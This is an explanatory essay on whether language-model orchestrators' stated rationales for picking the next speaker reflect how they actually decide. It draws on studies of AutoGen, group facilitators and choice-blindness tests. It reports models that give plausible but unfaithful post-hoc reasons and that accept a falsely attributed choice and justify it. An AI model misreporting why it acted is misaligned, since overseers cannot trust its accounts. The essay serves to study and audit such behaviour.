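# Stated reasons for speaker choice in multi-party dialogue: do they reflect how a language model decides?

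## How a language model picks the next speaker and gives a reason

Multi-party dialogue is conversation among three or more participants, human or AI, in which simple alternation does not settle who speaks next. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now help to run such conversations. They moderate chats among AI agents, prompt quiet people in online discussions, and decide whether an assistant should join in. A model used this way is called an orchestrator. It reads the conversation and decides who speaks next or whether an assistant should speak. Some orchestrators also write a one-sentence rationale, which is a reason in natural language that a model attaches to an action. The rationale may not describe how the model decided, though it is easy to read it that way.

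Suppose Ana, Ben and Cem are in a planning meeting, and Ben and Cem have done nearly all the talking for twenty minutes. Ben finishes a remark about the budget that is addressed to nobody, and an orchestrator gives the floor to Ana "because she has not been heard much". This is true, since Ana has spoken only twice. But her name also comes first in the list of participants that the orchestrator received, and Cem mentioned her a minute ago. Any of these three facts could have led the orchestrator to choose Ana, and its stated reason includes only the first.

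### Why there is rarely one right next speaker

People manage turns without an orchestrator. In 1974, the sociologists Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson set out a short list of rules that became the standard account of how they do it. If the current speaker selects someone, for instance by asking them a question, that person has the right and the duty to speak. If the current speaker selects nobody, anyone may start, and whoever starts first gets the turn (self-selection). If nobody starts, the current speaker may carry on.

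Ben's remark left the next turn open. Ana or Cem could reply, or Ben could keep going, and none of these would be a mistake. If Ben had ended with "Ana, what would that cost?", the orchestrator would have had almost nothing to decide.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts*, gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the last five messages of group chats and asked it to name the next speaker. It was right 69.7% of the time when the last message addressed a particular person, but 12.1% of the time, no better than guessing, when the message was open to everyone. About 95% of messages in their collection were open. They also trained two versions of an older model, GPT-3.5. The version trained to answer "anyone" for open turns was right 81.0% of the time overall, against 26.5% for the version trained to always give a name. Much of the difficulty seems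 to have come from requiring a name when nobody in particular had been addressed.

On an open turn, nearly every choice of speaker is acceptable, so nobody can detect a bad rationale by noticing a bad choice.

### Three ways to build the chooser

In the simplest design, a central manager chooses the next speaker. AutoGen, an open-source framework from Microsoft and several universities, lets developers build applications from AI agents that talk to one another. Its GroupChatManager runs group conversations by repeatedly selecting a speaker, collecting that speaker's response and broadcasting it to everyone else (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, *AutoGen*, 2023). A language model selects the speaker in response to a prompt that presents the conversation as a role-play game.

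That prompt does not request a reason in its default wording, which appears on Microsoft's reference page for the component, *agentchat.groupchat*. The model receives the available roles, the conversation so far, and an instruction to select the next role from a list. The messages before and after the conversation both end with "Only return the role." If the reply contains several names, or none, AutoGen sends a follow-up (at most twice, by default) with rules for extracting a single name. One rule is to take the first name in the reply if nothing better is available. The follow-up also contains the instruction "DO NOT provide a reason". If the retries fail, the software gives the turn to the next agent in the list.

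In such a chat, an agent named Ana might be chosen to speak next because the model returned her name, because her name came first in a muddled reply, or because she was next in the list when the retries ran out. The conversation would look the same in each case. If a user later asked the model why it chose Ana, it would probably give a sensible reason based on the discussion, even if the discussion had played no part in the choice.

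Microsoft has kept the central design in its newer Agent Framework, whose group-chat pattern became stable in July 2026, according to Microsoft's *Agent Framework's Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026). Developers can select the next speaker with a prompted model, custom code or a fixed rotation, according to Microsoft's guide to the pattern. The fixed rotation is a useful extreme case because "it was her turn" completely explains the choice.

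A different approach divides the decision among the agents. Nonomura and Mori (2025), in *Who speaks next?*, built a system in which four AI agents play the characters in a murder mystery game. At the start of each turn, every agent generates a thought (a plan for what to say or do next), a choice between "speak" and "listen", and an importance score from 0 to 9. The agent with the highest score among those that chose "speak" gets the turn, with ties broken at random. If all chose "listen", the previous speaker continues.

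A separate model call implements the first of the 1974 rules. It checks whether the latest utterance puts a question or request to a particular character, and if so, that character speaks next regardless of the scores. In one sample conversation that used scores alone, a character named Kozue asked questions for five turns in a row and the others never got to answer. Across 50 ten-turn conversations per condition, the combined system produced significantly fewer breakdowns, such as ignored questions, than scores alone or a random order with equal turns.

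Every speaker in this design comes with a thought and a score, but the scores probably often fail to single out one speaker. They bunched between 7 and 9, with Kozue at 9 half of the time and another character, Takeshi, at 9 in 41% of cases. A rough calculation from the published shares, treating the four scores as independent and assuming that all four agents want to speak, puts two or more agents level at the top on somewhat more than half of the turns. When Kozue is chosen from a tie with Takeshi, her thought might explain why she was a candidate, but not why she was chosen over him, because a random draw decided that.

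*Who Speaks Next?* (Nonomura and Mori, 2024), an earlier version of the work, prints the algorithm in full. The algorithm also has every agent generate a thought and a score on every turn, even when a question has already determined who speaks. A log of such a turn would show a high score and a plan next to the speaker, although neither affected the selection.

Inner Thoughts, the system that Liu and colleagues built after their prediction experiment, also has agents form thoughts and score them, but it adds a threshold for speaking. The team first had 24 people chat in groups and then explain, message by message, why they had spoken or held back. They drew eight considerations from the answers, including relevance to the topic, gaps in what the group knew, and balance, which includes making room for quieter members. In the system, an agent generates a batch of candidate thoughts after a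 new message or ten seconds of silence. A language model rates from 1 to 5 how strongly the agent would want to express each thought, and lists considerations for and against. On an open turn, the agent speaks if its highest-rated thought reaches the threshold. If none does, it may still give a quick reaction, with a probability that the user sets.

To get the final score, code multiplies the model's rating by 1.02 for every step since the agent last spoke. If the model rates a thought at 3.5 and the agent's threshold is 4.09, the setting for the most reserved chatbot in the user study, the agent stays silent at first. After eight steps the score reaches 4.10 and the agent speaks. The time since it last spoke changed the outcome, though the model's written considerations might concern only the topic. Here "because she has not been heard much" would be an accurate account of the decision,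 even if the model never wrote it.

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) also uses a threshold, but its model scores possible interventions in a conversation among people. Groups of three chatted online about which of three job candidates to hire. Each person held some information that the others lacked, and the group had to pool it to identify the best candidate. The software checked the chat every ten seconds. When it found a new message, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored three interventions from 0 to 100 for how helpful they would be at that moment: a summary, a nudge to a quiet member, and a devil's advocate message against an emerging consensus. If the highest score exceeded 70, a second GPT-5 call wrote the message. If someone posted in the meantime, the software dropped the intervention and started again.

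The scoring prompt includes advice on when to raise the score for a nudge, for example when one or two people dominate or when someone has been silent for the last eight to ten lines. A justification such as "Ana has been quiet" is therefore close to a paraphrase of the instructions. It may well be accurate, but the prompt supplied the wording whether or not it is. It also doesn't cover the whole decision, because in the version where the whole group sees the messages, the second call picks the person to nudge, and its prompt includes no request for a reason for that pick.

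The facilitator improved decisions in a randomised trial with 138 groups. Without it, 32.6% of groups agreed on the right candidate, compared with 56.5% with it, whether it messaged members privately or wrote to the whole group. The trial tested the facilitator as a whole, so it does not show how much the nudges contributed. It also did not test the justifications, and a facilitator could improve a group's decisions while explaining its own poorly.

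### Good predictions, unknown reasons

A model that understands meetings well enough may deserve more trust when it explains its choices. Models have become good at predicting turns. *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction* (Fukuda, Kano and colleagues, 2026) tested them on ten recordings from the AMI corpus, a collection of meetings in which four people play the members of a design team. The models had to predict who would speak next on turns where the speaker changed. Answers could name more than one person, so the score is F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed speakers and wrongly named ones. Guessing scores 25.0. The best of four conventional systems trained on this kind of data scored 40.3. Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model with no such training, scored 51.1 using only the transcript.

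On a subset of 347 utterances, Qwen3-14B, using text alone, outperformed twelve people who watched the video with sound and scored 60.1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which received sound and video as well as text, roughly matched them. The comparison may favor the models somewhat, because the participants were not native English speakers and had to remember the earlier conversation. People were still clearly better at telling whom an utterance addressed and whether the speaker was about to change.

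These results look much better than GPT-4o's on open turns. One likely reason is that GPT-4o had only five earlier utterances as context, whereas Qwen3-14B kept improving until it had about 40 and fell to 36.9 without the conversation history. The AMI scores also mix open turns with turns where someone had just asked a colleague a question.

But accuracy does not show why a model picked a speaker. Two systems could both correctly name Ana, one because she knows the budget and the other because it tends to name the first person on the list, and they would score the same on that turn. Removing the history shows that the history matters, but not which part of it mattered on a given turn.

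In one example from Fukuda and colleagues, Qwen3-14B writes out its reasoning about who will speak after participant D. It writes that A has been leading the meeting and that C "hasn't spoken much lately", and it predicts A and B. C's silence counts against C here, whereas Ana's silence counted in her favour. The two uses are consistent, because predicting who will speak is a different task from deciding who should. But the same fact can support either conclusion, and if the orchestrator had picked Ben, "because he has been leading the discussion" would have sounded just as good. A fitting reason is therefore very weak evidence that the model chose the speaker for that reason.

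### Before the choice, after it, or in a later call

Whether a rationale could have influenced the choice of speaker depends on whether the model wrote it before or after making the choice. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process, so a token can influence only the tokens that come after it.

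Suppose a model outputs "Ana has spoken twice, Ben and Cem fifteen times each. Next speaker: Ana." The first sentence is a reasoning trace (also called a chain of thought), which is text that the model writes before its answer or action. The trace was part of the input when the model produced the name, so it could have influenced the choice, but the model may have been going to choose Ana from the start. When Fukuda and colleagues turned off Qwen3-14B's reasoning, its score for next-speaker prediction fell from 51.1 to 48.1. The traces helped overall, but the model kept most of its skill without them, and an average score doesn't show what effect a particular sentence had on a particular choice.

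Suppose the model outputs "Ana, because she has not been heard much." The model writes the name before the reason, so the reason cannot have caused the choice. A reason that a model produces after the choice is fixed is called a post-hoc rationale.

The reason can also come from a later call, when a user or software sends the transcript back with the question "Why did you choose Ana?" The model then processes the text afresh, and unless the software saved the earlier reasoning and included it, the model has only the conversation and the name to work from. A different model could answer the same question, perhaps equally well. A user of AutoGen's default setup would get a reason this way.

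Published descriptions do not always make clear whether the model gives its reasons before or after its decision. For Inner Thoughts, Liu and colleagues describe a prompt in which the model first gives reasons for and against speaking and then assigns the rating. But their formula takes the rating from the first token of the output, which would put the reasons after the rating.

Córdova and colleagues print their output format, which shows the order in which the model writes. For each intervention, the model gives a score and then a justification of under 50 words, starting with the summary, then the nudge, then the devil's advocate. The justification for the nudge therefore cannot have produced the nudge's score, but the justification for the summary could have influenced it, because the model had already written that text.

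A reason given after the score can still be correct. GPT-5 can generate hidden reasoning before its visible answer, and if it did so here, it may have considered a participant's silence there and then repeated the point in the justification. Even without hidden reasoning, whatever raised the score inside the model may also have shaped the justification. The order rules out only that the model used the written justification to reach the score. An experiment would be needed to show whether putting the reason first changes the choice.

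### Faithful, plausible and merely incomplete

Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), distinguished faithful explanations from plausible ones. A stated reason is faithful if it reports the factors that actually produced the choice. It is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, whether or not it is faithful.

In Ana's case, a stated reason could easily be plausible but unfaithful. If the orchestrator picked her because her name was first in the list, "because she has not been heard much" would be such a reason. The transcript would confirm that Ana had been quiet, but not that the orchestrator picked her for it. Most people would find "because her name was first" a silly reason to give someone the floor, even though it would be the faithful one. This is why Jacovi and Goldberg warned against using human judgements of an explanation's quality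 to measure its faithfulness.

They also argued for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which suits speaker choice well. Suppose the orchestrator favoured Ana because she had been quiet, but Cem had been nearly as quiet, and Ana's place in the list decided between them. A rationale that mentions only her silence is incomplete but not false. Some omission is hard to avoid in a single sentence, and this one may be harmless for Ana, who wants to know why she was chosen to speak. It may matter to a developer, who would have no reason to suspect that reordering the names would have given the turn to Cem.

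## What the logged reasons say and what a log can show

If an orchestrator logs a rationale on every turn, the obvious way to find out how it decides is to read the log. Spitale, Nigro and Cross (2026) did this in *Understanding LLM Intervention Explanations in Multi-Party Human–Robot Interaction*, using 610 logged rationales from conversations between students and robots.

### 610 reasons from a shared-flat task

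Groups of two or three students sat around a table with two robots, a Furhat and a Nao. They had to agree on who would get which room in a shared flat and what each would pay, with a total budget of 2,000 Swiss francs. The 66 students formed 24 groups, and each group had 30 turns, or about 15 minutes. At every turn a language model decided whether a robot should speak, and if so which robot, what it should say and to whom. The model also wrote an explanation of its decision. It could choose only a robot as the speaker, which is a narrower choice than picking among everyone in a meeting.

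In some groups, both robots were "movers", whose role was to encourage progress towards agreement. In the rest, one robot was a mover and the other was an "opposer", which challenged proposals and suggested alternatives.

The researchers sorted the explanations with 22 codes, such as "encourage agreement", and grouped the codes into five themes. One researcher coded all the explanations, and a second independently reviewed a fifth of them. They agreed 77% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). That is respectable, but two readers can agree that an explanation is about fairness without knowing whether fairness affected the decision.

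| Theme | Explanations | Most common code in the theme |
|---|---|---|
| Managing agreement | 202 | Proposing a final solution and wrapping up (106) |
| Participation balancing | 167 | Waiting for people to finish their thoughts (91) |
| Highlighting negotiation goals | 152 | Sparking discussion or questioning an opinion (55) |
| Maintaining interaction | 59 | Echoing or summarising (26) |
| Understanding the conversation's state | 30 | Starting the discussion (22) |

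More than half of the explanations under "participation balancing" are about letting people finish, although the label sounds like the reason for choosing Ana. In the groups with a mover and an opposer, 83 explanations fell under this theme. A robot spoke on only 29 of those turns, and the other 54 explanations were reasons for staying silent. The 167 is therefore far higher than the number of times the orchestrator looked after quiet members.

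The robots' roles made little difference to how often the orchestrator stepped in. With two movers it intervened 226 times and held back 65 times. With a mover and an opposer it intervened 241 times and held back 78 times. The mix of themes did not differ significantly either. Where the roles differed, the orchestrator picked the mover 158 times and the opposer 83 times. (The paper also gives 153 for the mover, but only 158 fits the total of 241.)

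The choice of robot was closely associated with the stated reason. When the reason was managing agreement, the mover spoke 85 times and the opposer 9. When it was negotiation goals, the opposer spoke 58 times and the mover 29. These counts would look the same whether the reason determined the choice or the model chose a robot first and then wrote a reason that suited its role. The model had information about both roles, so either order was possible. The emphasis on agreement may also come partly from the mover's role, much as the justifications given by Córdova and colleagues' facilitator stayed close to its instructions.

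Spitale and colleagues call the texts "intervention explanations" and avoid the word "reasoning", because they do not claim access to the model's internal decision process. But elsewhere they claim more than the log can support, for instance when they conclude that sensitivity to turn-taking norms and procedural fairness was central to the interaction. They found that the explanations often mention turn-taking and fairness, but they did not compare the explanations with objective measures of the conversations.

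### Reasons to speak from models that nearly always speak

If a model logs "the group needs a summary" as its reason for speaking, a reader will assume that it would otherwise have stayed silent. That assumption looks doubtful for some models.

In *Designing Synthetic Discussion Generation Systems*, Tsirmpas, Androutsopoulos and Pavlopoulos (2026) simulated online discussions in which language models played both the users and a facilitator. The facilitator could respond or stay silent after each comment, and was prompted to act only when necessary. It intervened at nearly every opportunity, with little difference between facilitation strategies or between small and large models. Only Qwen-32B intervened less, probably because it failed to write the toxic comments that the simulated trolls were meant to post. No people took part, so the result may not fully apply to human groups.

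For a later study, *To Facilitate or not to Facilitate*, Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos (2026) asked ten experts in computational social science to read six-comment excerpts from real discussions and say whether they would step in as facilitators, either to encourage good conduct or to discourage bad conduct. Most of the experts preferred to stay out most of the time. Six open models, answering the same questions, chose to step in much more often. On 36 excerpts, none of the experts agreed with the majority of the models. In the five most extreme cases, people were telling stories or trading experiences, and the researchers suspect that the models treated neutral talk as a chance to give praise. The researchers did not ask the models why, because they consider both after-the-fact explanations and reasoning traces too misleading to use as evidence.

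A hypothetical example shows how this weakens a stated reason. Suppose an orchestrator speaks on 97 of every 100 turns when the group needs a summary, and on 93 of every 100 when it does not. Over 100 turns when the group does need one, the log will contain 97 interventions, each with the true statement that the group needed a summary. But if the need never makes the model stay silent when it would otherwise have spoken, about 93 of those interventions would have happened anyway. The need made the difference in about four of them, and the log doesn't show which four.

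The orchestrator in the shared-flat study was less extreme. It stayed silent on 143 of 610 turns, a little under a quarter. Its reasons for silence may be more interesting than its reasons for speaking. If speaking is close to a default, something must have led the model to choose silence on those 143 turns, though not necessarily the reason it wrote.

Reasoning traces have a similar problem, even though the model writes them before it acts. *When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models a prewritten helpful message and replayed a real group chat turn by turn until the model chose to post it. The people in the chat had already marked when they would have welcomed the message. The models posted before anyone's acceptable window had opened in 46.4% of cases, and after every window had closed in only 1.0%. Outsiders who did the same task were early 39.7% of the time,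 so part of the difficulty is that nobody can predict where a conversation is going. The best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, posted at someone's ideal turn more often than the outsiders did.

The traces varied far less than the timing. For the 13 models with readable traces, another model classified the argument made at the moment of posting. In 92.8% of cases, the argument was that the message fitted the current point in the conversation, and in 7.0% it was that the moment was right. Only 0.14% of traces (about six of 4,349) included any consideration of waiting for a later turn. Well-timed and badly timed messages must often have come with the same kind of reason. A message can fit the topic for many turns in a row, so its relevance does not explain why the model posted it on a particular turn.

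Models do respond to what is happening in a conversation, at least to some extent. Hale, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, had a 2023 version of GPT-4 read 1,782 disputes between a buyer and a seller, exchange by exchange, and score from 1 to 10 how much each situation called for a mediator. Disputes that ended in deadlock averaged 5.51, and those that ended in agreement averaged 3.16. Scores were also higher when the two sides later reported more frustration. The model had seen neither the outcomes nor the reports. When Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos asked models to predict where real facilitators had stepped in, some predicted an intervention nearly every time and others hardly ever. How readily a model favours intervening seems to depend a good deal on the model and on the question.

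Whether a stated reason reflects the decision also depends on the system around the model. *Jarvis* (Oh, Hiraki and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice assistant that supplies or corrects facts in meetings, using a document it receives beforehand. One model call looks for a missing or misstated fact, another checks whether the participants have already dealt with it, and ordinary code lets the assistant speak only if the problem persists. In synthetic meetings, the assistant spoke in 91% of cases where the group lacked a fact and stayed silent in 97% of cases where the group answered its own question or corrected its own mistake. "The group was missing a fact" is a much more credible reason from this system, because the assistant usually stays silent when the need goes away.

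All of this evidence concerns whether an assistant speaks, so it applies only partly to the choice of who speaks next. A manager like AutoGen's always gives the turn to somebody. In that setting, "the discussion needs to move on" is a weak reason for choosing a particular speaker because it would fit almost any candidate.

### Reading a log against the facts

A log shows which reasons an orchestrator gives, how often it gives them, and whether it applies them evenly. For example, if it gives the reason "has not been heard much" whenever it picks Ana to speak but never for Cem, who is just as quiet, it is applying that reason unevenly.

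Readers can also use a log to find false statements, if it includes the relevant facts. In *The Virtual Roundtable* (2026), a simulation of brainstorming among AI personas, the facilitator receives statistics on the group and on each persona after every comment. If such a facilitator wrote that one persona had spoken least, readers could check the claim against the latest statistics it had received.

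A stated reason can contradict the log and still be faithful to how the model decided. Suppose the orchestrator writes that Ana has spoken least, but the timings show that Cem has. The model may have miscounted and then acted on the miscount. A true reason, meanwhile, matches the log whether or not it influenced the choice.

Some developers log more than a one-sentence reason. Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, built a facilitator for three-person conversations that follows a playbook of 53 written rules. At each participant's turn, it outputs a rationale, a decision to speak or stay silent, a message if it speaks, and the rules it cites in support. The researchers argue that this makes its behaviour open to audit, and to some extent it does. An auditor could find every turn where the facilitator cited a rule about inviting quieter members and check whether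 the person it invited had been quiet. But the model picks the citations itself, so they, like any other stated reason, may not reflect how it made the decision. To find out whether a cited rule affected the decision, someone would have to delete it and run the turn again.

A log records only what happened, but explaining a choice also requires knowing what would have happened otherwise. In the planning meeting, Ana was quiet and her name came first in the list. If the list order never changes, the log contains no turn on which she was quiet and lower in the list, so even a thousand more turns from the same meeting would not show whether her quietness or her position explains the choice. Testing that requires moving her name and seeing whether the choice changes.

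### Three claims that need different evidence

How much credit logged reasons deserve depends on what someone claims they show. Wenshuo Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, separates three claims that people tend to treat as one. Wang was writing about models that account for human choices, for example by predicting which gamble a person will take and adding that the person is averse to losses.

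The weakest claim is that the model predicts decisions, and accuracy on new choices is enough to support it. The claim that it generates rationales needs evidence that readers find them coherent and plausible. The claim that it explains decisions needs evidence linking its explanations to whatever produced or shaped the choice. That evidence must also rule out weaker alternatives that would pass the same evaluation, such as a narrator, a system that is given the choice and then writes a sensible reason for it.

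The distinction also applies well to an orchestrator's account of its own choices. For example, the ratings that Hale and colleagues collected support the middle claim. Crowd workers compared GPT-4's interventions with those of untrained human mediators, and gave GPT-4 7.50 out of 10 and the humans 6.63 on whether the justification supported the intervention. This shows that GPT-4 writes convincing justifications, but a model that made up its reasons after choosing could have received the same ratings.

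The shared-flat log also supports the claim that the orchestrator generates rationales, but not yet the claim that they explain its decisions. To test the second claim, a researcher would have to state a specific hypothesis, such as that the orchestrator responds to unequal speaking time, and then compare its reasons with those from another source. The researcher could give a second model the transcript and the name of the chosen robot, and ask it for a reason for the choice. If readers found the second model's reasons just as fitting, the fit of the orchestrator's reasons would not be evidence of how it chose.

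The stronger claim is in one way easier to test here than in Wang's own case. A person makes a particular decision only once, but a developer can run an orchestrator on the same transcript a hundred times, with Ana's silence left in and with it edited out. Wang also values explanations for suggesting hypotheses, which a logged reason can do immediately. A developer who reads "because she has not been heard much" knows what to vary first.

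### An organiser who must show that turns were fair

A stated reason may be useful even if nobody knows whether it is faithful. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that researchers should judge models' explanations of their own outputs partly by whether people can act on them. They point out that tests of faithfulness also have problems. A model may answer the same input differently on two runs, or change its answer because of a missing comma, so it is hard to tell what an edit to the input has shown. They suggest treating an explanation as an argument for a person to examine. When a model acts by itself, its explanations can help people audit and contest its decisions.

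The paper explicitly presents actionability as a complement to faithfulness, not a replacement for it, and states that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon".

An organiser who uses an orchestrator to run a public meeting may have to show that it shared out the speaking turns fairly. The organiser would first need a tally of who got the floor and for how long, and the orchestrator's stated reasons add nothing to that tally. If Ana got two invitations to speak and Ben got twenty, the split is uneven however well written the reasons are. Asking participants whether they felt included can't replace the tally either. Liu, Kuo and colleagues cite earlier trials in which AI facilitators created an "illusion of inclusion" without making participation more equal.

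The rationales become useful when somebody complains. Suppose Cem asks why Ana got a turn that he wanted, and the logged reason is that she had said little. Cem can reply that he had spoken even less, and the organiser can check the timings and give him the next turn. This works even if the reason doesn't reflect how the model decided, because the dispute is about whether the facts justified the decision.

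Whether the stated reasons reflect how the model decides matters when the organiser wants to fix something. Suppose the orchestrator favours names near the top of the list but always gives a person's silence as its reason. The organiser reads the log and assures everyone that quiet people get priority. The list stays in alphabetical order, and at the next meeting Yusuf and Zoe wait as long as before. The organiser acted sensibly on the stated reasons but missed the cause, which was the order of the list.

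A promise of equal treatment also covers cases that never came up, such as one in which Zoe was as quiet as Ana. To find out whether Zoe would have got the turn in that case, the organiser would need to rerun the orchestrator on an altered transcript, ideally before the meeting.

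## Asking for the reason before or after the choice

To learn how an orchestrator decides, a developer can keep the transcript the same and ask for a reason before the choice of speaker, after it, or not at all. If the orchestrator picks Ana in all three cases, writing out a reason probably made little difference. If it picks her only when the reason comes first, asking for the reason affected the choice.

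The experiments below used tasks other than speaker choice, such as survey questions, gambles and quizzes. They show that it can matter a good deal whether the reason comes before or after the choice, but the effect on a particular orchestrator could be larger or smaller.

### When the reason comes first

Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, had language models play American survey respondents. Each prompt gave a person's political party and whether they rented or owned their home. The model then used four-point scales to rate its support for an affordable-housing project and to indicate how it would vote on it, once with the site an eighth of a mile away and once with it two miles away.

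Three open models with 12 to 14 billion parameters chose a speaker in three formats: the choice alone, the choice followed by a brief explanation, and a brief explanation followed by the choice. The rest of the prompt stayed the same. The table compares 360 answers per model in each explanation format with the matching answers in the choice-only format.

| Model | Answers that differed, choice then reason | Answers that differed, reason then choice | Average change in score, reason then choice |
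|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.6% | 20.6% | −0.161 |
| Phi-4 14B | 20.6% | 29.7% | −0.011 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.4% | 35.3% | −0.356 |

The models generated answers with some randomness, so two runs of an identical prompt would sometimes have disagreed. The choice-then-reason column gives only a rough idea of how often, because the prompt already included the request for an explanation when the model answered. This background disagreement is small for Qwen and Gemma, so most of the difference in their reason-first column probably comes from putting the reason first. For Phi it is large, and putting the reason first added only about nine points.

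Phi's changes also nearly cancelled out, with 15.3% of answers becoming less supportive and 14.4% more supportive. Gemma's average fell by about a third of a point, roughly the drop we would see if every changed answer moved one step towards opposition.

The reasons also changed with their position. Explanations before the choice mentioned distance more often, by 32 percentage points for Qwen, 34 for Phi and 14 for Gemma. Perhaps writing about a building site next door led the model to give more weight to how close it was. The experiment can't confirm this, because it did not test whether the content of an explanation changed the answer. It does show that a developer cannot use explanations from the reason-first format to account for choices the model made without explaining.

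The kind of explanation may matter as well. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models pairs of gambles, such as an 80% chance of losing 5,000 or a certain loss of 3,500. The first option loses 4,000 on average, so the certain loss is better for anyone who cares only about the average. Depending on the prompt, the models had to answer with "A" or "B" alone, with the letter and one brief sentence of explanation, or with the letter and a brief mathematical explanation.

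Most of the conversational models (those without special training in mathematical reasoning) chose the gamble with the better average more consistently when they had to add a sentence of explanation. Asking for a mathematical explanation often undid some of this improvement. Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, chose the better average less consistently with either kind of explanation. More than half of the reasoning models hardly changed, possibly because they work through a problem before answering anyway.

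Ge and colleagues did not separate explanations given before the letter from those given after it. Their result therefore shows that asking for an explanation can change a choice, but not that the content of the explanation changed it. For an orchestrator, even changing the prompt from "give a short reason" to "justify your decision in detail" could change who speaks next.

Sometimes the change is for the better. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) gave 12 open models questions with one correct answer and showed them the same wrong answer from seven other participants. Depending on the prompt, the participants belonged to the model's own group or to a different one. The groups were AI systems and humans, two families of models, or simply Blue and Green.

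When the models had to answer immediately, they switched from their own answer to the majority's wrong one in 13.3% of cases without group labels, 16.7% when the majority came from their own group, and 7.6% when it came from the other group. When they had to reason first, the three figures were 6.7%, 8.1% and 5.6%, and neither group figure differed significantly from the one without labels. The gap between own-group and other-group majorities shrank from about nine points to about two and a half. The general drop in conformity doesn't fully explain this, since conformity without labels only halved.

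Some of the effect remained with the meaningless Blue and Green labels. A majority from the model's own group raised conformity slightly, to 8.0%, and a majority from the other group lowered it to 4.8%. Group membership also mattered when one participant from the model's own group gave the correct answer against a wrong majority from the other group. Conformity then fell to 3.9%.

Reasoning helps a model find the correct answers to these questions. An open turn in a meeting has no correct next speaker, so reasoning may be less effective there at reducing the influence of a label such as "senior manager".

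### The orchestrator that explains itself may be a different one

Suppose an orchestrator uses AutoGen's default prompt, which requests only a name, and a developer wants to know why it keeps picking Ana. Adding "explain your reasoning first" to the prompt may change the picks. At best, the explanations describe the orchestrator's policy under the new prompt, meaning the rule, however complicated, that turns a conversation into a choice of speaker. With the original prompt, the orchestrator outputs no explanations and may follow a different policy.

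This could make an audit too reassuring. If reasoning weakens a preference for one group, a developer who audits the version that explains its choices will find less favouritism than participants experience in the version that doesn't. Soffer and colleagues point out that cost may push developers towards smaller models that don't reason, where group labels had their full effect.

The developer can check for the problem by running the original prompt twice and the prompt that asks for a reason once, all on the same hundred transcripts. The two original runs show how often the choice of speaker changes when the prompt stays the same. If asking for a reason changes the choice no more often than that, the explanations are at least about the choices the model makes under the original prompt.

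Comparing totals could miss changes in individual choices. In the housing experiment, Phi's average score barely moved although nearly 30% of its answers changed. An orchestrator could likewise give Ana the same number of turns but at different points in the conversation. It is simpler to always keep the request for a reason in the prompt. Each turn then takes longer and costs more, but the developer audits the policy that actually runs.

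### People who explain choices they did not make

Psychologists have long asked whether people can accurately say afterwards why they made a choice. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. People can be unaware that something influenced them, and they tend to explain their choices by naming a cause that seems plausible.

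In the best-known example, recounted in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), people choosing among four identical pairs of stockings preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position, and they instead talked about differences between the pairs that did not exist.

Philosophers and psychologists still disagree about what this shows. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics criticise introspection for the wrong thing because they misidentify what it is supposed to reveal. The argument has some merit, since a shopper might be right that one pair felt finer to her and not know that its position had affected the feeling.

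*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a more direct test. Participants looked at photographs of two women and chose the more attractive one. The researcher then handed them the photograph they had chosen or, on some trials, secretly gave them the other one, and asked for the reasons for their choice.

Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 13% of these trials. In the rest, they explained why they had preferred a face they had just rejected. The researchers called this choice blindness. The explanations of swapped choices were similar to those of real ones in emotion, detail and confidence, according to the British Psychological Society's account of the study. Interviews afterwards suggested that participants had missed the swap and had not just been too polite to mention it.

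According to Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion*, an independent focus group had judged the two women equally attractive. The choices were therefore close, and the result may be weaker evidence about choices that people care about or find easy.

Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, presented choice blindness as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work. In the stocking study, researchers could detect the influence of position only across many shoppers, and any one shopper might have had a real reason. Choice blindness has the advantage that, on each trial with a swapped photograph, the researcher knows the participant is explaining a choice they did not make.

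Wu repeated the test with text. Fifty people recruited online compared pairs of AI responses and picked the better one, and on 200 trials the next page showed the rejected response as their choice. They noticed the swap on 9.0% of these trials. One participant chose a response that linked the name "morning star" to Venus, then praised the other response for its accurate information, although it wrongly described Lucifer as a planet.

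But some participants who missed the swap gave reasons that fitted the response they had originally chosen. So a reason given after a choice can still partly reflect it, even when the person has lost track of what they chose.

### Telling a model that it chose the other response

Wu also tried the swap on 15 language models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. Each model read 200 pairs of responses, and for each pair it chose one response and justified its choice. The next message attributed the opposite choice to the model and asked it to elaborate. If the model had picked B, for example, the message began "Great, so you preferred Response A".

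Nine of the 15 models almost always corrected the mistake, accepting the false choice in at most 1.5% of trials. The other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%. In one exchange, DeepSeek-V3 picked response B and called response A "unhelpful and repetitive". After the swap, it praised A for being direct and focused, and criticised B.

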